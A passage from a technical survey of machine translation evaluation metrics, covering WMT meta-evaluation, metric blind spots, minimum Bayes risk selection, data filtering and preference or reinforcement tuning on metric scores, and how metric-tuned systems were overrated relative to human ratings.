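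A check by the 2024 organizers shows how much individual systems can depart from the average. They refitted each curve with one system left out, then measured how often a difference above the threshold came with a significant difference in the ratings. On English–German, this share ranged from 50% to 100% for COMET-22 and from 17% to 100% for CometKiwi, depending on the omitted system. The organizers warned that the thresholds do not replace human evaluation.

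Thresholds also transfer poorly between languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) built translations of matched quality in several languages and found that nine metrics scored some languages higher than others. An average gain across languages can therefore hide the changes in individual languages.

### What neural metrics have in common

The WMT25 entries came from many organizations but used only a few pretrained models. XLM-RoBERTa underlies COMET-22, BERTScore, YiSi-1 and entries from several independent teams. Google, Nvidia, Charles University and the University of Amsterdam all built entries on Gemma 3. If a pretrained model gives nearly the same representation to two different names, or to a literal and an idiomatic phrase, every metric built on it can inherit that weakness.

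COMET-22 and the version of CometKiwi in the test were also trained on the same data. For the 2026 test, WMT offered developers direct assessments from 2016 to 2022, MQM ratings from 2020 to 2024 and ESA ratings from 2025. If WMT raters regularly miss some kind of error, metrics trained on their ratings learn to miss it too, and this appears as agreement in a test against new WMT ratings.

There is evidence that training on WMT data makes metrics look better at WMT than elsewhere. In 2024, Vilém Zouhar and others compared metrics on WMT's usual subjects and on biomedical texts, and the metrics trained on human ratings appeared to be overfitted to WMT's subjects. The 2024 WMT organizers thought such overfitting likely, since these metrics are trained on past WMT data and then tested on very similar data.

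Developers add synthetic examples to fill gaps in the ratings. For XCOMET and MetricX, they generated kinds of bad translations that raters seldom see, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, and labelled them as bad. These examples teach a metric about faults that its developers anticipated. When two teams generate similar examples, their metrics may still have the same gaps.

### Blind spots

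WMT looks for such gaps with challenge sets. Outside researchers submit translations designed to mislead metrics, the metric developers score them alongside the ordinary test data, and the researchers analyse the scores. In 2025, the researchers found that metrics could overrate fluent but irrelevant text, had a systematic gender bias and gave unstable scores to very poor translations. The metrics also agreed poorly with raters on languages with little data. These results do not count towards a metric's official WMT score, so a metric can rank near the top despite a known weakness.

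One weakness closely resembles the idiom example. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) examined social media posts, which are full of slang and cultural references. On 29% of the validation samples, XCOMET scored the translation above 0.7 although human annotators had rated it 1 or lower. Cultural errors made up 26% of the dataset but 47% of these overrated samples. Translations with more severe errors scored higher, by 7% on CometKiwi and 31% on XCOMET. The proposed explanation is that the worst errors come from literal translation, which stays close to the source wording. A system trained on either metric could therefore raise its score by translating slang word for word.

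Names are another weak point. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) took 705 English passages with reference translations in German, Chinese and Korean, damaged the references in seven ways, and scored the same system output against the clean and damaged versions. A sound metric should not give a higher score because the reference has become worse. XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL did so in at most 7% of cases for typing errors, flipped negations and added sentences. When names were replaced with other names, XCOMET did so in 27% of cases and MetricX in 23%. These rates rose to 38% and 30% for passages with the fewest replaced names, which are the closest to real use because most real references with a name error have only one.

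Replacing names in the references also changed how the metrics ranked translation systems. Of the 36 pairs formed by nine systems, up to three changed order under XCOMET and MetricX, and up to eight under chrF. The gap between the scores of XCOMET and a related reference-free metric was hardly better than chance at identifying references with replaced names.

However, the exact rates are doubtful. Changing a name in a reference should make it less similar to a correct translation, yet chrF scores rose by 43 points on average, and they rose most where the fewest names had changed. GPT-5.5 produced these references and may have changed more than the names. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model's versions may have stylistic regularities of their own. They also examined 288 English–German translations in which raters had found no error. XCOMET's average score was 0.961 where the reference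 was sound and 0.910 where it was flawed. But the scores from CometKiwi, which uses no reference, fell just as much, so the passages with flawed references may have been harder.

*REBEAL* puts the wrong name in the reference, but a badly trained system would put it in the translation. The results suggest that metrics often fail to check names against the source, but this test does not measure how much a system could gain by getting names wrong. Flawed references are still common enough to matter. In the three language pairs that WMT rated with MQM in 2024, the human references ranked from second to ninth among the entries, and 19% to 42% of their segments contained errors.

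### One system among twenty

Suppose a metric agrees perfectly with raters about 19 systems, and a twentieth system was trained on that metric. Raters rank it 15th, but the metric ranks it 5th. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and the metric reverses ten of them. Even if the metric is completely confident in every reversal, its SPA falls by only 10/190, to 0.95. That is higher than any official SPA in the 2026 table, although the metric is badly wrong about the one system whose developer relies on it. If the error occurs in only one of eight language pairs, the metric's average SPA falls by less than 0.01.

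The mix of systems in the test affects a metric's grade in other ways too. MQM separates errors of adequacy, where a translation fails to convey the meaning of the source, from errors of fluency, where it reads badly. Shayegh and Kazemi describe the balance between them by

*β* = Var(adequacy) / [Var(adequacy) + Var(fluency)],

with both variances taken across systems. When *β* is close to 1, the systems differ mainly in adequacy, so adequacy largely determines the human ranking, and a metric that ignores fluency can still do well. Now let a developer tune a system on that metric. The system may become less fluent in return for small gains in adequacy, and the metric's high WMT grade will have given no warning.

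Shayegh and Kazemi propose giving some systems more weight than others to reach a chosen balance. Weighting makes the test fit a particular purpose better, but it cannot show how a metric would score a kind of system that nobody entered, because it only changes how much each system already in the pool counts.

### Does WMT already include tuned systems?

In WMT's defense, many teams at WMT25 submitted systems that used MBR decoding or were trained on a judge's scores. A metric that overrates these systems will disagree with the human raters, which will lower its grade.

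The reply is persuasive if enough systems have tuned on the same metric. If 6 of 20 systems have done so, they form 84 pairs with the other 14. If the metric confidently reverses a quarter of these pairs, its SPA falls by 21/190, or 0.11, which is slightly more than the gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and XCOMET in 2026. Many entrants exploiting the COMET metrics would therefore explain that family's poor results that year.

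But longer segments, unfamiliar languages and new kinds of reference could also cause poor results. Working without a reference does not by itself explain CometKiwi's low score, since Gemini also worked without one and came first among the official entries. Gemini is also a much newer and more general model, which could explain its lead even if the entrants did no tuning.

SPA cannot separate these explanations because it uses the absolute difference between the two *p*-values, so random disagreement and consistent favouritism towards tuned systems lower it in the same way. A better test would keep the sign of the difference. For each pair with one tuned and one untuned system, a researcher could use the metric's scores to calculate the confidence that the tuned system is better, then subtract the same figure calculated from the human ratings. An average well above zero would be evidence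 of favouritism, provided that the same calculation gave about zero for pairs of untuned systems placed in arbitrary order. WMT25's public records contain much of the data for this test.

The choice of systems for human rating would still distort the answer for 2025, because automatic scores influenced it and systems that metrics overrated were more likely to be chosen than systems they underrated. The 2026 rules remove this problem, but testing metrics on this year's entrants still provides little evidence about how they would score a system optimized harder next year, whose outputs may contain faults that were rare in this year's pool.

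*Hy-MT3* shows that the judge validated on WMT ratings can differ from the judge used in practice. Tencent's team built a judge called TransRubric to measure progress and guide the development of its models. The team validated TransRubric on the WMT26 ratings with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the underlying model, and obtained an SPA of 0.920. But it scored its own translation models by running TransRubric on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. The WMT result therefore supports the method more than the two judges that produced the published scores.

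The team did compare those two judges with people, on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The judges' ten repeated scores of one translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 points across ten human annotators. The judges agreed with the expert-revised preference in only 59.9% of pairs, which was better than the annotators' average of 54.7% but far from reliable. Repeated runs mostly repeat the same errors, so the judges' consistency is weak evidence of their accuracy.

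A second judge rated the new system less favorably. For translation between Chinese and 32 other languages, TransRubric scored Tencent's largest model at 94.06 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 94.07, while a GEMBA prompt run on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored them at 90.72 and 92.29. TransRubric measured a gain of 3.6 points over Tencent's previous model, but GPT-OSS-120B measured only 0.3. The larger gain could be a self-confirming improvement, or GPT-OSS-120B could be failing to detect real progress. Human ratings of these outputs could settle the question, but TransRubric's high agreement with raters at WMT cannot.

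## Exploiting COMET-style metrics through candidate selection and data filtering

Researchers can test how a metric behaves under optimization by selecting translations that score highly on it, or by training a model to produce them. They then inspect the results, score them with other metrics or ask people to rate them. Studies from 2022 and 2023 used this method to look for particular faults. Since 2024, researchers have also measured how far the faults extend to related metrics, which matters to developers who tune on one metric and evaluate with another.

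### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, trained translation models between German and English, drew 100 candidates for each test sentence and used several metrics to choose among them. The candidate chosen with COMET sometimes had the wrong number or name, even though most of the candidates had it right. For example, a German sentence said that someone called Green left a band in 1970, but the chosen translation gave the year as 1980.

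About 4.5% of numbers were wrong in translations selected with BLEU or chrF++ (a variant of chrF), compared with 7.2% for a version of COMET trained on direct assessments and 16.6% for one trained on MQM ratings. To find out why, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to human translations and measured how much the score from the first version of COMET fell. The average drop was 0.037 for changing a number and 0.068 for changing a name, but 0.232 for the same kinds of change to an ordinary noun. The gap remained when COMET compared translations with human references instead of other candidates, so imperfect references do not fully explain it.

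Beam search, the standard way to find a translation to which the model assigns a high probability, does not use COMET. It made fewer mistakes with numbers and names than selection with any of the metrics.

Retraining COMET only partly fixed the fault. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with damaged numbers and names to its 640,000 training examples and gave these lower scores. In English–German translations selected with the retrained metric, the overlap of names with the reference rose from 54% to 60%, compared with 62% when selecting with BLEU or chrF++ and 70% for beam search. The WMT 2020 test hardly distinguished the retrained metric from the original, as their correlations with human ratings differed by no more than 0.006 on average.

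### Sentences that fit every reference

Candidate selection is limited to what the system already produces. Training on a metric can take the system much further, as Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found with a method called minimum risk training. For each source sentence *x*, the model generates candidates *ŷ* (12 in their experiments), and a metric compares each one with the reference *y*. Training then reduces the expected loss

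Σ *P*(*ŷ*|*x*) Δ(*ŷ*, *y*),

where *P* is the model's probability for the candidate and Δ is a loss that falls as the metric's score rises. The model learns to make high-scoring candidates more probable.

With BLEURT as the metric, the English–German model's BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became strongly negative. The model had stopped translating and instead produced the same German text, about a well-located hotel with helpful staff, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. For another 386, it produced a copy that differed in one capital letter. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

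Yan and colleagues traced the hotel text to the translation training data, which contained many similar reviews, so the model could easily produce them. The collapse did not happen when the same method trained models to translate into English, and the other metrics stayed stable or improved. Adding the ordinary translation loss, which rewards the exact words of the reference, prevented the collapse.

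Training on COMET caused no such breakdown. COMET rose by 13%, and UniTE, another regression metric built on XLM-RoBERTa, rose by about 10%. BLEURT rose by less than 2%, and BLEU fell by 15%. The translations may have improved in ways that only COMET and UniTE could detect, or the two metrics may share errors. Yan and colleagues had no human ratings to decide between these explanations, and they warn that comparing metrics cannot expose a fault they all share.

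COMET also has universal translations. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, found them by deliberately searching COMET-22. They first adjusted a vector, standing in for a translation, until COMET gave it high scores across the whole WMT23 test set. They then used a second model to turn the vector into text. Finally, they replaced the text's tokens one at a time, keeping each replacement that raised the score.

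The English–Japanese result is a meaningless string of Japanese fragments, symbols and a Czech word. On the WMT24 test set, which played no part in the search, it averaged 79.1 on COMET (with scores multiplied by 100), while real translations by M2M100, a small translation model, averaged 71.4. An English–German text beat M2M100 more narrowly, by 67.8 to 66.0. Word-matching metrics scored the Japanese string lower than M2M100's translations. On chrF, the string got 2.7 and the translations got 21.4.

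A developer would notice hotel reviews or random symbols immediately, and a quick chrF check would catch them too. The wrong year in the sentence about Green is more worrying in practice, because the translation reads well, shares nearly all its words with a correct one, and could easily appear among a working system's candidates.

### Scores that change while the translations stay the same

In 2024, Zouhar and colleagues showed that software version and arithmetic precision can also make COMET scores misleading. They scored the same English–German output with two versions of the COMET software and got 0.796 from the old one and 0.837 from the new one. That gap is more than twice the difference of 0.018 at which raters are 80% likely to show a significant preference. For English–Chinese, the old version gave the higher score, 0.911 against 0.862. Running COMET with 8-bit arithmetic on a CPU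 raised the English–German average from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of system pairs it ranked correctly fell from 89% to 39%.

A developer who compares a new score with a published one could report a gain without having changed any translations if the two scores were computed with different software or settings. Scoring both systems the same way solves this problem, but it doesn't remove errors shared by the training and evaluation metrics, which remain even when everyone uses the software correctly.

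CometKiwi uses no reference translation, so its input doesn't specify the target language. A filter based on it can let through fluent text in the wrong language unless a separate program identifies the language first. COMET's scores also depend on the general level of the ratings it was trained on. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained it without the lowest quarter of the English–German ratings, its average score for the same English–German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A filter that applies one threshold to every language pair would probably keep too much data from pairs whose training ratings were high.

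### Choosing with one metric and grading with another

By 2024, many researchers knew not to grade MBR output with the metric used to select it, and used a different one. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) point out in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that nobody had tested whether this was enough. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them using one metric at a time. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step.

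When MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of Google's metric at the time, chose the translations, six other neural metrics scored them above the greedy ones. XCOMET-XXL's average score rose from 82.3 to 84.4, and that of the largest CometKiwi model rose from 76.8 to 78.3. Human raters, however, judged the chosen translations to be worse than the greedy ones. COMET-22, BLEURT and chrF scores did fall, so a developer who checked them would have seen a warning that was absent from the XCOMET scores.

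For the human evaluation, professional raters marked errors under MQM in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs. Selection with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. It was significantly worse in some cases, including with MetricX for Chinese–English and with MetricX-QE for English–Malayalam, even though other neural metrics had shown significant improvements. Selection with several metrics together did improve on greedy decoding.

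Metrics from different companies can share an error, as one Chinese sentence shows. A buyer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies "not yet" and says it can go out in the afternoon. Selection with MetricX and selection with XCOMET-XXL both produced a translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. The rater deducted 10 points for accuracy. Both metrics also scored this translation above the correct greedy one when given the human reference. COMET-22 and CometKiwi scored it lower, although they belong to the same family as XCOMET. Membership in the same family is a reason to suspect a shared error, but it does not determine which metrics will make it.

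Across the language pairs, selecting translations by a single metric often improved fluency or style but reduced accuracy. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older translation systems had more to gain from better fluency, whereas Gemini's greedy output was already fluent. They also note that MetricX does not use the source sentence in MBR decoding, so a translation with a fluent mistake can be selected if many candidates share that mistake.

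The results varied widely between types of text. In English–German news, the error score rose from 1.95 with greedy decoding to 3.28 with MetricX-QE, but in speech transcripts it fell from 3.59 to 2.60. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only one person rated each translation, although the same person rated every version of a given passage. All the candidates came from a single model.

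### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues define metric interference formally, in a way that covers training as well as selection. A metric *M* normally scores a system's output *h*(*x*) for a source *x* and reference *r*:

*q̂* = *M*(*x*, *h*(*x*), *r*).

Under metric interference, a metric *M*′ has helped to determine the output, so the score becomes

*q̂* = *M*(*x*, *h*(*x*; *M*′), *r*).

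The two metrics may be identical, or their scores may correlate for reasons other than translation quality. In the two-judge model, that extra correlation comes from the shared error *S*.

In direct interference, such as MBR decoding, the system uses the metric *M*′ to choose its output. In indirect interference, such as data filtering, *M*′ affects the output through the system's weights *θ*, so the output is *h*(*x*; *θ*(*M*′)). Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, and they tested one case of each.

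### Filtering the training data

In the filtering experiment, Pombal and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, each on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million. They selected the pairs at random, with CometKiwi, or with the reference-free version of XCOMET or MetricX. The table gives the models' scores for English–Chinese.

| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | COMET | chrF |
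|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 76.78 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 79.28 | 26.57 |
| XCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 77.51 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 78.74 | 24.04 |

Each of the three filtering metrics gives its highest score to the model trained on the data it selected. COMET, which was not used for filtering here, gives its highest score to the CometKiwi model. Nearly every metric scores all three filtered models above the one trained on random data, and chrF does so for two of the three. Filtering therefore probably did improve the translations, but the scores don't show which filter was best.

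The metrics had selected very different data. CometKiwi and MetricX had only about 4,800 of their 80,000 pairs in common. XCOMET and MetricX shared about 30, whereas two random selections would share about 640. Metrics that rank translation systems similarly can evidently differ in which web data they score highest, perhaps because the top-scoring pairs in such a large pool are unusual.

The self-preference is much weaker in the other three directions. For German–English, the models trained on XCOMET's and MetricX's selections each scored worse on the metric that selected their data than the model trained on randomly selected data. For English–German, the model trained on XCOMET's selection scored 63.0 on XCOMET, while the one trained on CometKiwi's scored 69.7. CometKiwi's data produced the best model on almost every metric in all three directions. Filtering can bias a later comparison,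 but this experiment gives little reason to think the bias is usually large. Nobody collected human ratings of the filtered models, so the size of the bias is unknown even for English–Chinese.

### Choosing among 20 candidates

For direct interference, Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2-7B, a language model that Unbabel specialized for translation. The model produced 20 candidates per sentence, and MBR decoding chose one. These are the English–Chinese results:

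| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

COMET selection raised the COMET score by 1.16 points, or 0.0116 on the usual scale. Between ordinary systems, a lead of that size would mean that raters prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. CometKiwi and MetricX scores also improved, but BLEURT and chrF scores declined, so whether the developer reports progress depends on the metric used for evaluation.

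The fall in BLEURT is less reliable than the fall in chrF. It was only 0.34 points, and it almost disappeared with 50 candidates or with the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower. In the other three directions, selecting candidates with COMET raised BLEURT. chrF fell in every direction, so the disagreement is mainly between neural metrics and metrics that match words or characters.

Prompted and specially trained language models show the same self-preference. When Prometheus 2, an open model built for judging, chose Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

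### Which sentences cause the disagreement

An average may not show whether a metric overrates every sentence slightly or some sentences a lot, so Pombal and colleagues looked at score changes sentence by sentence, again in English–Chinese. As a baseline, they compared greedy decoding outputs from the 70-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Tower, because no metric had chosen these outputs. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of the change for more than 70% of sentences.

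They then compared the smaller model with and without COMET selection. The two metrics still agreed for about 63% of sentences, not much less than before. But in nearly all the disagreements, which made up roughly a third of sentences, COMET now rose while chrF fell. On sentences where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

COMET and BLEURT scores for different translations of the same sentence had a correlation of 0.75, which probably explains why selecting with BLEURT also distorts COMET scores. Pombal and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a single related metric for evaluation. They also propose MintAdjust, a correction that uses other metrics' scores to predict what the interfering metric's score would have been without the interference.

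The comparison with chrF does not prove that COMET was wrong. If COMET measured quality perfectly and chrF were noisy, choosing by COMET would still raise COMET scores on sentences whose chrF scores did not change. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with human ratings from WMT24. They took one system that used COMET selection and one that did not (GPT-4), and compared each with four others that had not used COMET. The distortion appeared again. For a given difference in human ratings, the system that used COMET selection had a larger lead in COMET score.

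### Does chrF punish good paraphrases?

A defender of neural metrics can reply that a fall in chrF may be a good sign. A natural phrase often shares fewer characters with the reference than a literal one, so it gets a lower chrF score even when it is the better translation.

The data from Freitag and colleagues support this reply, because relying on chrF would have meant rejecting a real improvement. Their English–German test set had two human translations, so one could be scored against the other. The human translation scored 60.9 on chrF, below the 62.5 for beam search output, although it had less than a fifth as many error points. Selecting candidates with BLEURT lowered chrF from 62.5 to 57.7 and BLEU from 34.3 to 25.4, yet raters found fewer errors. Major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7. Optimizing for chrF raised chrF to 64.1 but left the translations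 with slightly more error points than beam search.

In the same paper, Freitag and colleagues also found the opposite outcome when they used two early reference-free COMET metrics, COMET-QE-20 and COMET-QE-21, to pick the best of the 1,000 candidates. Professional translators rated the English–German results from 0 to 6.

| Translation chosen by | COMET-QE-20 | COMET-QE-21 | chrF | Human rating |
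|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 62.5 | 4.47 |
| BLEURT (MBR) | 43.4 | 10.8 | 57.7 | 4.67 |
| COMET-QE-20 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 52.2 | 4.05 |
| COMET-QE-21 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 44.3 | 3.44 |

If a developer had selected translations with COMET-QE-21 and, following the usual advice, graded them with COMET-QE-20, the score would have risen from 36.0 to 43.5 while the human rating dropped by a full point. Swapping the two metrics gives the same pattern. This is the harmful form of self-confirming improvement. COMET-QE-20 also gave nearly the same score to the translations that raters liked best and those they liked least.

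Some of the chosen translations had nothing to do with the source. Freitag and colleagues think MBR decoding is safer because it compares candidates with one another, which penalizes outliers, whereas a reference-free metric scores each candidate alone. But MBR decoding needs good candidates. With a smaller translation model, BLEURT selection raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered the human rating from 4.31 to 3.55.

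A fall in chrF is thus a reason to look at the translations, but it cannot show whether they have improved. In the table, chrF fell for the best output as well as the two worst, although it fell most for the worst one. A rule based on the size of the fall would still need human ratings to set the threshold.

### Why selection helped in 2021 but not in 2024

BLEURT selection improved translations in 2021, but in 2024 Kovacs and colleagues found no general benefit from selecting with a single metric. Their raters did not assess BLEURT selection, so the choice of metric could explain some of the difference. Better translation systems are another likely cause. In the 2021 English–German test, the human translation was far better than the machine's. In the 2024 study, Gemini's greedy output had fewer error points than the human references in all six language pairs.

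The two-judge model suggests why this would matter. If most candidates are now good, so that the variance of true quality falls from 1 to 0.25 while that of the shared error stays at 0.5, the spurious share of the apparent gain rises from a third to two thirds. This can happen even if the metrics are no worse than before.

Current metrics have trouble telling good translations apart. *In the Blind* (2026) compared three of them with human ratings of WMT25 output. In pairs of translations of the same passage, each metric agreed with the human preference only 56–58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Among the translations that raters had scored highest for each paragraph, the correlation with the human score was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for XCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. A developer who uses CometKiwi to choose between two strong translations is therefore selecting largely on its errors,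 which a related evaluation metric may share.

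## Training translation models on metric scores, and what human raters found

A translation model trained on metric scores can produce translations that the metric overrates, even without further selection. WMT's human raters have scored several such models, alongside general-purpose models not tuned for translation.

### From scores to preference pairs

In 2024, Haoran Xu and others introduced contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a relative of DPO designed for translation. For each source sentence *x*, they took a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by their own model, ALMA. They scored all three with the largest versions of CometKiwi and XCOMET. The translation with the highest average score became the preferred one, *y*⁺, and the one with the lowest became the rejected one, *y*⁻, even if a human had written it. Training then minimizes

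−log σ(*β* log *P*(*y*⁺|*x*) − *β* log *P*(*y*⁻|*x*)) − log *P*(*y*⁺|*x*),

where *P* is the model's probability for a translation and *β* is a constant. The first term falls as the preferred translation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The second keeps the preferred translation probable in its own right. DPO also compares each probability with that of a frozen copy of the original model, which CPO leaves out to save memory.

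Xu and others evaluated their translation model with the same two metrics that had labelled its training pairs. They recognized that this could bias the evaluation, so they retrained the model with labels from only one metric, and the other metric still showed an improvement. However, both metrics belong to the COMET family, so they could share the error that the test was meant to detect.

Hippolyte Gisserot-Boukhlef and others re-examined CPO later that year. CPO raised the labelling metric's score more than ordinary training on good translations did, but results on other metrics were unstable and could differ between neural and word-matching metrics. When all the candidate translations came from the model being trained, with none from outside systems, the gains were similar and the results were more consistent across metrics.

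Developers can also create preference pairs by correcting the errors a judge finds in a draft. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cohere did this for its WMT26 entry. The current model drafts a translation, and a judge marks the errors. If the judge finds none, Cohere discards the example as too easy. Otherwise another model fixes the marked errors, and the judging and fixing repeat until the judge finds no major error or ten rounds have passed. The draft becomes the rejected translation and the corrected version the preferred one. The pairs therefore target the model's own mistakes, but only those the judge detects.

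Early human checks at Cohere found that the model handled idioms badly. To fix this, Cohere used a synthetic training set of 512,000 sentences, filtered by a language-model judge with the GEMBA-ESA prompt, mostly keeping translations that scored at least 70. If the judge overrated literal translations of idioms, the new data would teach the model the same mistake.

### From scores to rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model produces several translations of one source text, and the judge scores each of them. Training converts each score *r* into an advantage,

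(*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes translations with positive advantages more probable. Suppose a judge gives four translations 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.85. The advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Scores ten times as far apart would give the same advantages. When all four translations are nearly equal in quality, the small differences in their scores may consist mostly of judge error, and the division turns them into a full-strength training signal.

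Cohere used a related algorithm with a language-model judge as the reward. It measured progress on the WMT25 test with GEMBA-ESA, averaged over 14 languages:

| Training step | GEMBA-ESA score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuning for translation | 76.2 |
| DPO on corrected drafts | 80.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.0 |
| Second, lighter DPO | 81.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved adequacy but made translations worse in a few low-resource languages. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere attribute this to the judge's weakness in those languages. They reversed the decline with the second round of DPO.

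GEMBA-ESA both filtered the training data and graded the steps, so the ten-point rise could be partly self-confirming. On the WMT26 test, the finished system scored 83.6 on GEMBA, compared with 76.5 for Command A+, a general model built on the same foundation. On an older test set, the finished system scored slightly lower than Command A+ on XCOMET, 80.6 to 81.0. The test sets differ, and XCOMET agreed poorly with human raters at WMT26, so its scores can't show that the gain was false.

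### First by AutoRank

At WMT24, Unbabel's Tower-v2, which chose its outputs with COMET-based selection, came first by automatic metrics on every language pair, but human raters did not place it first on all of them. For 2025 the organizers added more metrics to the automatic ranking, AutoRank. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* lists five: GEMBA-ESA run on GPT-4.1 and on Command A; MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL, trained metrics that use a reference; and CometKiwi-XL, a trained metric that does not.

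AutoRank puts the metrics on a common scale by subtracting the median system's score on each metric and dividing by the distance between the best score and the 25th percentile. This scaling keeps a few very bad systems from compressing the differences among the rest. AutoRank then averages the five results with equal weights and rescales the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems. Trained metrics therefore carry three-fifths of the weight, and the COMET family carries two-fifths. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, whose metrics are unproven, AutoRank used only chrF++.

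The organizers acknowledged that averaging might not be enough, since trained metrics correlate with one another and developers may have optimized against language-model judges too. Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entry built on Tencent's 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model, was optimized against both kinds of scorer. According to Kocmi and colleagues, it used GRPO with two rewards, the trained metric XCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA prompt run on DeepSeek-V3. AutoRank included the smaller version of XCOMET and two language-model judges that also used a GEMBA prompt.

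Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by AutoRank in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Human raters put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group of systems in 14 of 16 pairs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT in only three (Korean, Italian and Czech–Ukrainian). The table shows five pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had a perfect AutoRank of 1.0.

| English into | Gemini's AutoRank | Gemini, human score | Shy, human score | Gemini, human rank | Shy, human rank |
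|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean (MQM) | 2.5 | −2.7 | −2.5 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Chinese | 4.0 | 83.8 | 88.2 | 6–11 | 2–4 |
| Czech | 3.4 | 88.7 | 87.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 1.8 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Japanese | 2.5 | 85.8 | 79.9 | 2–4 | 8–12 |

The ranks count the human translation as an entry, and a range such as 8–12 covers systems whose ratings were too close to separate. MQM scores are negative, so a score nearer zero is better. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranged from 4 points ahead of Gemini in Chinese, where raters and AutoRank both ranked it higher, to 14 points behind in Icelandic. In Korean, the two were too close to separate.

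### What the metrics overrated

The individual English–Czech scores show where AutoRank's preference came from. The last row is Laniqo, a smaller entry that Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues trained with CPO (*Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task*, 2025).

| System | XCOMET | CometKiwi | MetricX (nearer 0 is better) | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
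| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 0.633 | −6.2 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 0.658 | −5.5 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.565 | 0.628 | −6.5 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.576 | 0.630 | −6.6 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 0.643 | −6.5 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while GPT-4.1 scored Gemini higher and Command A scored them almost equally. In a more extreme case, XCOMET scored Laniqo above Gemini, although Laniqo's human score was more than 22 points lower. The language-model judges scored Laniqo far below Gemini, as human raters did, but they wrongly scored GPT-4.1's translations above Shy-hunyuan-MT's.

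The pattern extends beyond these systems. In the Czech evaluation, the seven general-purpose language models had human scores from 75.6 to 88.7, and none scored above 0.576 on XCOMET. Six other entries scored above 0.576, with human scores from 66.1 to 87.1, and the developers of all six had used preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Among systems with similar human scores, XCOMET therefore tended to score the tuned ones higher, which shared error would produce.

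Algharb is an exception. It combined preference tuning with MBR decoding and quality estimation, yet scored only 0.552 on XCOMET and 76.7 in the human evaluation, much closer to the pattern for general models. In English–Chinese, it ranked fourth on AutoRank but first with human raters, so tuning on judges does not always make a system look better than it is. The Czech evidence is also limited because one person supplied all the ratings.

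Shared error cannot explain every first place either. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in English–Maasai, where AutoRank consisted of chrF++ alone, which was not one of the system's rewards. Raters placed it sixth, with 4.8 points out of 100, but they also scored the human translation below 10, so the Maasai results are weak evidence about any system.

### How much of the improvement was real

In human ratings, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system in 10 language pairs among constrained systems, which must have open weights and no more than 20 billion parameters. It also beat some much larger models, scoring 80.2 in English–Russian compared with 73.6 for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. A model that had only learned to exploit XCOMET would be unlikely to do so well.

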